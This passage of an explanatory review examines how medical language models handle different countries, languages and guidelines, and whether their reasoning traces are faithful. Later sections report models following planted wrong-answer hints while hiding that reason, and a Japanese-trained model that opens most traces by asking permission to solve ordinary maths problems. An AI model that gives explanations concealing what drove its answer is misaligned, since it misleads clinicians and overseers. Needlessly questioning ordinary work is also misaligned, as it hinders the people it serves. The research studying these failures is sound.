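Gemini models also wrote these cases and graded the answers, which could favour some kinds of error over others. Both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems, so the 11-point gap is not an estimate for Uganda, where it could well be larger because the available drugs and tests differ more.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, published in March, covered more countries. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines issued in nine countries and regions or by two international bodies, and used a model to write a conversation between a patient and a clinician around each one. They then measured whether eight models could spot the recommendation in the finished conversation, name the guideline it came from, and give the same advice themselves when the conversation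 stopped just before the clinician's answer. Six of the eight are shown here:

| Model | Spotted the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

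The last column matters most to a patient. Identifying a recommendation already in the conversation is much easier than generating one, which explains why Llama-3-8B matched GPT-5 in the first column but gave the right advice only a third as often.

GPT-5 was best at naming the guideline in most regions, but Chinese-developed models did better on guidelines from mainland China. Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may have paid more attention to Chinese guidelines. That is plausible, and it would mean that a model's home market affects which health system's guidelines it identifies best. But the researchers wrote conversations in English, German and Chinese, so the language may have changed along with the country. A model that can name a guideline also may not follow it.

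The adherence scores are probably too low. A reply counted only if it contained one particular recommendation, so a reply that sensibly asked another question first would fail. Human reviewers judged about 44% of a sample of replies to be partial matches, which the automatic score had to count as either right or wrong. GPT-5's score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that 37% of its advice was wrong.

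None of the nine countries and regions is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The collection includes guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO), which many poorer countries adapt, but a ministry of health in one of those regions would still need to run the test on its own guidelines.

### When the marking scheme comes from another country

A test can also measure local fit incorrectly. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in Mumbai, runs a WhatsApp chatbot called Myna Bolo that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) gave the chatbot 330 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. It answered 244 and scored consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

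Two of the researchers read the answers to find out why. When a user asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla. The marking criteria required a list of fish from the American market. When a user asked what it costs to have an IUD (a contraceptive coil) fitted, the chatbot said government hospitals do it free and gave a price range in rupees for buying one at a pharmacy. The criteria called for American insurance rules and a price in dollars. For an Indian user, the chatbot's answers were better than the ones the criteria required.

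A question about the law on breastfeeding in public, which didn't mention a country, is less clear-cut. Myna Bolo replied that India has no law against it and suggested using a shawl for privacy. It lost marks for leaving out American law and the differences between countries. A chatbot that serves only women in Mumbai can assume the user means India, but a general chatbot should explain that the law varies or ask where the user lives.

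Some of the other marks look fair. One user, who had given birth two weeks earlier, wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and could not sleep. She asked for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. HealthBench's criteria included mentioning antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that patients in India need a prescription for these drugs and that a chatbot shouldn't recommend them. Patients in the United States need a prescription too, and the chatbot could have told her, without prescribing anything, that effective treatment exists. Depression after childbirth can be dangerous, so local custom is a poor reason to excuse an answer that starts with home remedies.

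Dey and colleagues give examples of unfairly low marks but don't count how many there were. The two reviewers also co-wrote the paper, and the evaluation focused on the chatbot's answers in English. The examples do show that an answer can score low because the marking criteria, rather than the advice, are suited to another country. The physicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan found the same problem with ambulance phone numbers.

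### Traditional medicine

Checking a model's advice against local custom is riskier than checking it against local guidelines. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five medically tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on African herbal medicine. They compiled more than 130 country-remedy pairs across ten countries, and report that the models tended to prefer Western drugs unless the prompt steered them towards local practice. They treat this preference as cultural bias.

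In one of the test's two tasks, the model chose from two herbal remedies and two Western drugs. The full version of the question described a patient and asked which commonly used herbal plant was most appropriate. A model that picked a Western drug had failed to answer the question, but that failure is weak evidence of what it would recommend to a patient who simply asked for help. Another version left out the patient description and asked only for the "most appropriate answer" from the four options, so the question had no correct answer.

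The other task gave the model an unfinished sentence about a patient and compared how likely it was to finish with a Western drug or with a herb:

bias score = cases where the Western drug is at least as likely as the herb ÷ all cases

A score of 1 means that the model always favours the drug. But models tend to give higher probability to words that appear often in their training data, so the name of a common drug may be rated more probable than that of a rare plant for reasons unrelated to treatment.

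The score measures bias only if the herb works as well as the drug. Nimo and colleagues therefore kept a remedy only if it met WHO guidelines on traditional medicine and published research had found its results and safety comparable to those of an established drug. This filter is right in principle, but surprisingly, about a hundred remedies passed it. Several of the uses in their sample entries, such as "respiratory issues" and "digestive disorders", are too broad to support a comparison with any particular drug.

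Their leading example is malaria. They count a reply to a Nigerian user as culturally adapted if it mentions bitter leaf, a common local remedy, but not if it gives only standard advice, even though they describe the standard reply as medically accurate. The mother whose child has had *degedege* needs a chatbot to recommend proven drugs over local remedies. If it suggested bitter leaf and she waited a day to see whether it worked, the child could die.

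Nimo and colleagues also cite an estimate that roughly 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. Widespread use doesn't show that a remedy works, and the figure may be a poor guide to what people do in an emergency. Most families in the Tanzanian study of fatal malaria had turned first to modern medicine.

A model still needs accurate information about herbal remedies, because a patient may already be taking one and it may interact with a prescribed drug. A patient who feels dismissed may not mention the remedy again. A good reply to a question about bitter leaf would identify the plant, ask whether the child has had any, and explain that it can't replace malaria treatment. The Hausa study used a question about whether a traditional remedy was enough and marked the answer against Nigerian guidelines, which are a better standard here than custom.

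### One answer for every language, or answers adapted to culture

Researchers disagree about whether a model should give the same answer to a medical question in every language, a dispute that Bui and colleagues reviewed in September 2026. Those who favour consistency treat any difference as an error, while those who favour adaptation think that a correct answer can differ between cultures in content as well as wording.

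The best argument for consistency across languages is that differences between answers are usually mistakes. Bui and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English, and rated depression as less severe. Respect for Chinese culture does not justify those differences. Cultural details can also make models less accurate. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei (2026) added cultural cues to medical questions, and accuracy fell even though a clinician confirmed that the cues left the correct answers unchanged. If developers encourage models to adapt their answers, some patients will get worse medical advice because of their background, and the developers may not notice because they expect the answers to differ.

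The best argument for adaptation is that the "same answer" usually comes from the United States or Europe. Most multilingual benchmarks translate the questions and keep the original doctors' answers, without asking doctors elsewhere whether they agree. A model that matches those answers can therefore name a drug that the local clinic doesn't have. Adaptation also matters for communication. Bui and colleagues cite workshops in Latin America where citizens and health professionals stressed that culture is closely tied to money, transport and distance, and that families often make decisions together. Some illness concepts also have no English equivalent, so an answer that leaves them out may not address what the patient asked.

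Both arguments are right, the first about errors that follow from the language or the patient's identity, and the second mostly about facts that differ between health systems. A model could satisfy the main concern on each side by giving two patients in Madrid the same answer in Spanish and English, and giving patients in Madrid and Oaxaca different answers in Spanish.

Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach leaves patients better off, so they asked professionals which they preferred. They surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 medical professionals, 121 language technology researchers and 57 anthropologists. Respondents chose between the view that language should not affect the answer, which should rest on current science, and the view that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture whose language the user writes in, because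 language is tied to cultural identity.

In the medical group, 35% of respondents in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States chose adaptation. At least 75% of anthropologists in every country chose it. The language researchers were divided, with about 61% choosing consistency on average.

With 53 to 60 medical respondents per country, each of those percentages could be off by about 13 points. The German preference for consistency is statistically distinguishable from an even split, and the German and American results are statistically distinguishable from each other. The Spanish and American results could each come from an evenly divided profession.

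A bigger problem is that neither option mentions the country where the patient lives. A doctor who thinks advice should follow national guidelines, whatever language the patient writes in, has no good option and might choose consistency because language shouldn't matter, or adaptation because health systems differ. The survey shows professionals disagree about the general principle, but it can't show whether they would disagree about a particular question, such as which malaria drug to recommend.

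Bui and colleagues sampled no low-income countries. They think support for adaptation would probably be stronger where traditional medicine plays a larger role. They may be right, but doctors there also see patients who arrive late because they tried a traditional remedy first, and might favour consistency for that reason.

Models role-playing these doctors are not a substitute for surveying the doctors themselves. Bui and colleagues gave 11 models the same survey and told them to answer as medical professionals from the three countries. The models chose consistency 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the real professionals, and did not reproduce the differences between countries.

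### Sorting five questions

The dispute becomes more manageable when it is about particular questions. In each of these five, some or all of the answer should be the same everywhere:

| Question | What should stay the same | What depends on the place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does ibuprofen lower a fever? | The whole explanation | Only the wording |
| At what age should I start bowel cancer screening? | Why screening helps, and which symptoms need a doctor at any age | The starting age, the test on offer and who pays |
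| Which drug should a child with malaria get first? | A child who has had a convulsion needs urgent care | The current national policy and what the clinic has in stock |
| How high is my risk of breaking a bone from osteoporosis? | Age and low bone density raise the risk | The risk tool and the point at which doctors start treatment |
| Which fish can I eat while pregnant? | Avoid fish high in mercury, and cook fish thoroughly | Which fish are on sale and affordable |

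Only the first answer, how a drug works, is exactly the same everywhere. If a model explains this differently in Swahili and English, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong.

The recommended age to start bowel cancer screening varies by country, although the biology of the cancer is the same. American guidelines recommend starting at 45 for people at average risk, while England's national programme sends its first invitation at 50. The two countries have largely the same evidence but weigh costs and benefits differently. Where there is no screening programme, the most useful answer may be which symptoms to watch for. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the right screening advice for the user's country.

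The correct answer to the malaria question depends on the date as well as the country, as Tanzania's switch from chloroquine shows. Giving the whole answer a single mark is a mistake, because a reply that names the current drug but tells the mother to wait until Monday is far more dangerous than one that names an outdated drug but tells her to take her child to hospital at once.

For osteoporosis, a model should name the risk tool it uses so that the patient's doctor can check the result. Diet in pregnancy depends on the household as much as the country. If an Indian woman is vegetarian, even an accurate list of Indian fish won't help her.

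A benchmark could mark the constant part against one standard in every language, and the local part against a named, dated national guideline. Dey and colleagues propose a similar approach for HealthBench, which would keep the existing questions but add checks that specify the region and date.

### Asking where the user is

To give advice that fits the local health system, a model has to identify which system the user is in, and language is a poor guide. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions in Swahili about malaria drugs, 60 from Tanzania, 30 from Kenya and ten from elsewhere. If it assumes every Swahili speaker is in Tanzania, it will apply the wrong country's policy to 40 of the questions. Asking which country the user is in takes each user only a few seconds.

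English is an even weaker clue to the user's country. The Ugandan doctors wrote their notes in English, so a model that guessed the country from the language might have assumed the United States. Guessing also fails for migrants, such as a Spanish speaker in Chicago who needs the American screening age explained in Spanish.

The question should not delay urgent advice. The mother in the invented case needs to read "take your child to a hospital now" before anything else, and that advice is the same in every country. The model can then ask where she is to help her find the nearest hospital. A chatbot that serves a single country or clinic can skip the question, since whoever sets it up can enter the location once.

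The Gemini models followed American guidance too often even though they were given the region for each case, so besides having the location, the system must find the right guideline. That is much harder when the user doesn't know what is wrong, as with a mother who writes about a fever and a convulsion. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five guidelines from a list of 354 titles, it included the right one in 97% of treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but in only 56% of cases where it had to work out the diagnosis from the symptoms.

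National guidelines don't record which drugs are in stock today either. The neurologist who commented on valproate suggested that the clinician enter which drugs are available and affordable before each visit. This takes little typing and gives the model information that training text in any language can't provide.

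## Which language a model reasons in and whether its written reasoning can be trusted

When the Tanzanian mother writes to a chatbot in Swahili, the model may write a long reasoning trace in English, which she never sees, before answering in Swahili. If premise 3 is right, that English trace is a defect. To judge this, we need to distinguish the language of her prompt, the language of the trace, and the model's internal computation, which may not be in any language.

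Models often reason in a different language from the prompt. Molavi and colleagues trained one small model on both English and Swedish questions. It reasons in English whichever language the question is in, and only its final explanation is in Swedish. *HealMed* examined the visible reasoning traces of HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, and found that seven of nine were mostly in Japanese for Japanese questions, while all seven were mostly in English for Thai questions. These samples are tiny, but they show that a model's behavior in one language is a poor guide to its behavior in another. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures accuracy, the language of the trace and the language of the answer separately.

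### What researchers find inside the model

Inside the model, each token is represented by a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer modifies. At the end, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token it could write next:

p = softmax(W × h)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state from an earlier layer, which roughly shows which word the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

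In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens on four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in earlier layers before the model output the French nouns. Grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not appear in English first.

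They then had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, it did for 41% of words in Aya-23, 55% in Llama 3.1, 69% in Mixtral and 71% in Gemma 2. Aya-23 was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four models, while Gemma 2 was trained mainly on English. The Mandarin figures are the clearest because some Dutch, French and German words are spelt the same as in English, and the logit lens can't show which language those words belong to.

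An English word that shows up in an earlier layer might have no influence on the output. Schut and colleagues therefore also added numbers representing a topic, such as animals, to the hidden states to push the model towards writing about it. Numbers derived from English sentences generally worked better than those derived from sentences in the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the presence of English words in earlier layers, because the added numbers affected what the model wrote.

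*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) compared hidden states for the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. In the first layers, they formed a separate cluster for each language. The clusters moved together in the middle layers and separated again in the last layers. Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others.

The researchers then searched for the units, or neurons, that move a sentence towards the shared region, and switched off the top 1,000, about 0.2% of the total. They tested the effect on general-knowledge questions that the model had been answering fairly well. In Llama 3 8B, the score (word overlap with the correct answer, maximum 1) fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch. Switching off random neurons lowered scores by 0.04 at most. The shared region therefore seems to matter, at least for languages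 close to English.

The effect was much weaker in Japanese (0.66 to 0.51) and Korean (0.64 to 0.58). This fits the theory poorly, because these languages start furthest from the shared region, so the neurons might be expected to matter most for them. Other neurons may do the same job, or the model may rely less on the shared region for these languages.

### Why a shared space is not the same as thinking in English

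Tezuka and Inoue assumed, without testing it, that the shared region is English. They located its centre by averaging the hidden states of English sentences with those of their translations. Their results show that languages share a region, but other evidence is needed to show that the region is English.

Much of that evidence comes from the logit lens, which may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states in models with seven to nine billion parameters. One method compared each hidden state with typical hidden states for sentences in each language, instead of converting it into words. On the same questions, it found less English than the logit lens did, and more of the prompt's language. Nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language, so Bayazit and colleagues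 can't say which method is right.

A hidden state can be close to an English word and still represent more than the word means. Suppose that after a model reads *degedege*, its hidden state combines features such as "fit", "small child", "fever" and "danger". The logit lens might display this state as "seizure", because that is the closest common token, even though "seizure" leaves out the child and the fever.

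Schut and colleagues also found signs that models store facts and languages partly separately. They asked for a country's capital in two languages and blended the hidden states from the two versions of the question. Accuracy stayed roughly between the model's accuracy in each language, and the blend mostly affected which language it answered in. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, similarly found that three small models represent the differences between languages in largely separable ways, with more overlap between related languages. They tested only eight European languages.

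Other evidence fits a shared space better than hidden translation into English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that support for the correct answer developed similarly through the layers across languages, although the hidden states for high-resource languages were closer to those for English. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation. If a model internally translated every question into English without loss, the original language should give it no advantage.

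None of this shows that a model understands *degedege*. A model trained on too little Swahili could place the word near "shivering" even in a perfectly language-neutral space, and the mother would get bad advice. The concern should therefore be whether the model preserves her meaning, not which language it computes in, and these studies did not test medical Swahili.

### The cost of making a model reason in the user's language

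The language of the written trace is easier to control. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. Simply telling a model which language to think in often failed. One 32-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, almost always thought in English when told to think in French.

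The researchers then forced the language by writing the first words of the trace themselves. They inserted a sentence meaning "By request, I will start thinking in French", or the equivalent in another language, and let the model continue. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over the 11 languages:

| Test | Traces in the requested language, told then forced | Accuracy, told then forced |
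| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 94.0%, 98.8% | 70.2%, 71.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.3%, 96.6% | 40.3%, 33.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.3%, 97.9% | 25.5%, 17.0% |

Forcing the model to reason in the desired language did not lower its accuracy on the easy problems, where it had mostly followed the instruction anyway, but it reduced the number of correct answers on the competition problems by a third. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on as few as 100 worked solutions in the desired language. The model then used that language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

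*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning in English was generally more accurate than reasoning in the language of the question. The advantage was larger for low-resource languages, and for graduate-level science than for school mathematics. The model used to mark the reasoning traces also detected more checking of intermediate results and more division of the problem into smaller steps in the English traces.

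But reasoning in English led to translation errors. Saji and colleagues examined the wrong answers that QwQ-32B gave after reasoning in English and counted those caused by translating the question, which the model would have avoided by reasoning in the original language. On school mathematics, these made up 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On graduate-level science, the share ranged from 44% down to 33%.

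These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. If a model gets 20 of 100 Swahili problems wrong and translation causes 77% of the errors, about 15 answers are wrong because of translation. Switching to Swahili reasoning might fix those 15 but make more than 15 of the 80 correct answers wrong, as the overall accuracy figures suggest. GPT-4o-mini classified which errors were due to translation, and judging what would have happened in another language involves some guesswork. Still, if so many errors come from translation, a model that translated the question more carefully and then reasoned in English might do better than either approach.

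Both studies compare whole runs, so their results may reflect the language of the question as well as the language of the reasoning trace. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) separated the two effects in mathematics. The language of the trace had a large effect by itself, and accuracy fell faster on difficult problems when the trace was in a low-resource language.

### Training a model to reason in Japanese

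Forcing a model to reason in a language it rarely uses for reasoning may exaggerate the disadvantage of that language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese. The training started from Swallow, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with extra pretraining on Japanese text, and used reinforcement learning to reward Japanese traces and correct answers.

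After training, every trace was in Japanese, even when the question was in English. The extra pretraining was essential. When Jinnai put the original Qwen3-8B through a similar process, only six of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps. Before rewards could teach a model to reason in Swahili or Hausa, a developer would need a lot of text in that language.

The Japanese-reasoning model was competitive with models reasoning in English on most English tests of mathematics, science and coding, but it did worse on several tests in Japanese. It also scored below Swallow on Japanese moral judgments (86.7% against 88.3%) and on a test of cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%).

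Jinnai suggests that training on mathematics and coding made the model lose some of its social knowledge. That seems likely, since the model also did worse on moral questions that came from English speakers. The study shows that switching the reasoning trace to the local language doesn't automatically help, even on questions about local culture. It doesn't show that reasoning in Japanese harms cultural understanding, because the training could account for the lower scores.

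The model also began 84.8% of the traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The mathematics didn't require this question, and reinforcement learning had apparently reinforced the phrase by accident. A Japanese reader could understand every word of such a trace and still be misled about what the model was doing.

### Instructed, forced and swapped traces

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also compared telling a model to think in a language with forcing it to. They then tested whether traces in different languages are equally good and whether the answers depend on them. Most of their models were Qwen and Llama models retrained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, and these have names beginning with "R1". The others were from the Qwen3 family.

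The first comparison used general-knowledge questions with four options in 15 languages. These are some of the results for two models:

| Model and language | Accuracy when told | Share of trace in the language | Accuracy when forced | Share of trace in the language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, English | 77% | 96% | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B, French | 72% | 1% | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B, Swahili | 48% | 2% | 24% | 96% |
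| R1-Llama-70B, Hindi | 65% | 4% | 75% | 73% |
| R1-Llama-70B, Swahili | 63% | 6% | 62% | 90% |
| R1-Llama-70B, Yoruba | 40% | 9% | 36% | 94% |

Qwen3-14B lost half its accuracy in Swahili and did no better than random guessing. It lost eight points in French but also six in English, where forcing did not change the language, so most of the French loss may come from the inserted sentence rather than from reasoning in French.

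Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to reason in the user's language often reduces accuracy, but in their largest model, R1-Llama-70B, it raised accuracy in nine of the 15 languages and lowered it in four. Perhaps the instruction does some harm even when the model ignores it. The effect depends heavily on the model, so a clinic shouldn't assume that the loss of accuracy will be large or small.

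The swapping experiment used 250 school mathematics problems (MGSM) and one model, R1-Qwen-14B. The researchers gave the model a problem in one language with a trace it had written for the same problem in another, and asked for the final answer straight away. Accuracy on Chinese problems fell from about 0.88 with the original traces to 0.40 with traces in Telugu, a language of southern India. Accuracy on Telugu problems rose from under 0.30 with the original traces to 0.87 with Chinese ones. The scores with the original traces were calculated from other figures in the study.

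The model could therefore answer a Telugu question if it had a good trace to follow. But this doesn't prove that reasoning in Telugu was at fault. The model had written the Chinese trace after reading the question in Chinese, so the swap removed any misreading of the Telugu question along with any bad reasoning in Telugu. In the mother's case, a model might misunderstand *degedege*, or it might understand the word but reason badly in Swahili.

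Other swaps show that accuracy depends on more than the content of the trace. Given Swahili traces, the model scored 0.33 on English problems and 0.26 on the Swahili problems the traces came from. When the researchers machine-translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English before inserting them, accuracy was usually higher than with the originals. The translation was supposed to keep the steps the same, so the model seems to make better use of reasoning when it is in English.

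The researchers also checked whether a borrowed trace led to correct answers on the same problems. Agreement was higher between related languages, such as English and German, and between high-resource languages. In one comparison between Bengali and French, only 61% of the problems the model solved with at least one of the two traces were solved with both.

### Damaging a trace to see whether the answer changes

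If a model's answer depends on its trace, damaging the trace should change the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the same mathematics problems, using forced traces. They removed the first, middle or last third of the trace in a truncation test, and changed a number in its final sentence in an error-injection test. For example, if the trace ended with "so she has 12 + 6 = 18 eggs", they might change 18 to 21 and see whether the model answered 21.

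They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

A model that gets 80 problems right before the change and 20 after has a relative drop of 75%. The larger the drop, the more the answer seems to depend on the trace, and the more faithful the trace is on this test. These are the drops after error injection:

| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
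| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 16% | 71% | 75% | 73% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 44% | 13% | 76% | 70% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 84% | 87% | 72% | 73% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 87% | 86% | 82% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 23% | 14% | 13% |

In the first two rows, R1-Qwen-32B usually ignored the false number in English but followed it in Swahili. By this test, its Swahili traces were more faithful, which contradicts the common claim that English-centric training makes reasoning less faithful in other languages. But the model was much less accurate in Swahili. Before the change, it solved roughly 45% of the problems in Swahili and 96% in English.

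Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their reasoning traces in other languages than in English. This holds for the larger R1 models, with exceptions such as Chinese in R1-Llama-70B, but not for those with seven or eight billion parameters. The pattern is weaker in the truncation test, where removing the last third of R1-Qwen-32B's trace reduced accuracy by 27% in English, 26% in French, 16% in Chinese and 43% in Swahili.

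Qwen3-32B hardly reacted to false numbers in any language. The researchers suspect it had seen the problems during training and remembered the answers. If so, its low scores are weak evidence of how it would behave on a new problem.

A large drop is also only partly a good sign. A model that ignores a false final number may have memorized the answer, or it may have computed it from the earlier steps, which would be a sensible use of the trace. A careful nurse who reads "12 + 6 = 21" and writes down 18 would score as less faithful on this test than a nurse who copies 21.

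These results therefore give premise 3 little support, even though they seem to favour traces in the user's language. If a model depends more on its Swahili trace because it has less knowledge to draw on, a nurse can learn more from the trace about how the model reached its answer, but the answer is also more likely to be wrong.

### From school mathematics to medical knowledge

A model can often recall a medical fact without reasoning, but it has to work out a mathematics problem. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They used multiple-choice questions in eight languages to compare subjects that depend mainly on knowledge with mathematics and logic. The knowledge subjects included clinical knowledge and professional medicine, with up to 250 questions each, as well as world religions and global facts.

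In one test, researchers had another model replace one word in the reasoning trace with its opposite, then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. On the knowledge questions, the change noticeably affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among knowledge questions that a model had validly answered in both languages, the false word changed the answer only in Yoruba for 80 questions and only in English for nine. For mathematics and logic, the counts were 73 and 40.

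Resck and colleagues' explanation is that a model relies on its trace when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in Yoruba than in English. A mistake in the trace would therefore be more likely to change the model's answer in Yoruba. This explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of question, because a model has to work out a mathematics problem in any language.

The explanation is incomplete. As expected, models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on the trace. But within a single language, they did not rely on the trace more for the answers they were less confident about. The pattern was also weak in one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results cover only the minority of cases in which the models gave a usable answer.

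All four models were open and had at most eight billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also used only open models, because these tests require control over the model's written reasoning. Neither study shows how a frontier model behaves when a patient describes symptoms in Swahili.

### Faithfulness in medical reasoning

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three proprietary models on 100 English-language questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% correctly, Claude 4.1 Opus 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%.

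In the first experiment, each model gave an answer with up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, which happened for only about 10% of the steps.

The other 90% may still have contributed to the model's answers. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can lose one and still get the answer from the rest. A doctor would send a two-year-old with a convulsion and a high fever to hospital, and would do the same without knowing the temperature. The experiment also altered the question rather than the trace. It tests whether the model needed a cited fact to reach its answer, which is a much stricter standard than whether the model used it.

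Removing a step lowered average accuracy by one to five percentage points in all three models, so it did slightly more harm than good. The researchers report that removal improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading because the two rates cover different questions. ChatGPT's rate of improvement was 28 points higher than its rate of harm, but the improvement rate covers only the eight questions it had originally got wrong, while the harm rate covers the 92 it had got right.

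The hint experiment gives much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question, sometimes pointing to a wrong option:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Loss of accuracy, in points | Mentioned the hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
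| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Without the hint, the models had answered about nine in ten of these questions correctly. With it, they usually gave the wrong answer, and two of the three almost never disclosed the reason. A clinician reading such an explanation would see medical arguments for the wrong diagnosis and no sign that the hint had produced it. Claude disclosed the hint more often but followed it about as often as the other two.

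An explicit hint is an extreme case. Developers train models to follow what users tell them, and a line stating the correct answer looks like an instruction. A referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test this. In another experiment, the correct answer in the examples was always option B. This pattern hardly influenced the models, so they don't follow every misleading cue.

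Laypeople may not notice when an answer is poor. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions patients had posted online. The physicians found clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. These findings are only suggestive because there were so few raters.

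An earlier study, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), also found weak links between medical explanations and answers. On 30 licensing-exam questions, GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful, and those from the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less faithful. These models and the three that Afolabi and colleagues tested are now out of date, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

These failures occurred in English, so reasoning in English does not make a trace faithful. But the failures don't support premise 3 either, because nobody in these studies asked the same medical questions in another language. Resck and colleagues cite a multilingual study in which models almost never mentioned misleading hints. They point out that a trace can determine the answer and still leave out the hint that shaped it. A Swahili trace could therefore pass the error-injection test but fail the hint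 test.

### Choosing a language for the trace

A model may answer more accurately when it reasons in English, but a patient or clinician who doesn't read English can't check that reasoning for mistakes such as a misread symptom or the wrong age. In any language, readers can't tell from the written reasoning alone whether the model used it to reach its answer.

A well-argued answer may be less likely to be correct in some languages than in others. When Bazoge and colleagues had physicians score the medical model BioMistral-7B, the quality of its reasoning correlated more strongly with the accuracy of its diagnoses in English (0.75) than in French (0.60). A French-speaking doctor who trusted the model whenever it argued well would be wrong more often than an English-speaking doctor who did the same.

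One compromise is to let the model reason in English and then explain itself in Swahili. This keeps the accuracy of English reasoning and gives the mother something she can read. But the explanation may leave out a doubtful step or give a reason that does not appear in the trace. A translation of the trace would be better for checking the model's reasoning, although mistranslation could introduce or hide mistakes.

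Asking the model the same question again in Swahili does not produce such a translation. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the traces of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on academic, commonsense and science questions in seven languages, using only cases where the model was right in both languages. The average step-by-step similarity was between 0.50 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two English traces for differently worded versions of the same question were more alike. An English-speaking doctor's approval of the English trace therefore doesn't extend to the Swahili one.

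The best choice also depends on who will read the trace. A doctor who trained in English may prefer the English trace, provided the patient's own words appear beside it. The mother mainly needs a correct answer she can understand and a short statement of how the model interpreted her words. Systems such as Med-CoReasoner are meant to avoid the choice by reasoning in both languages.

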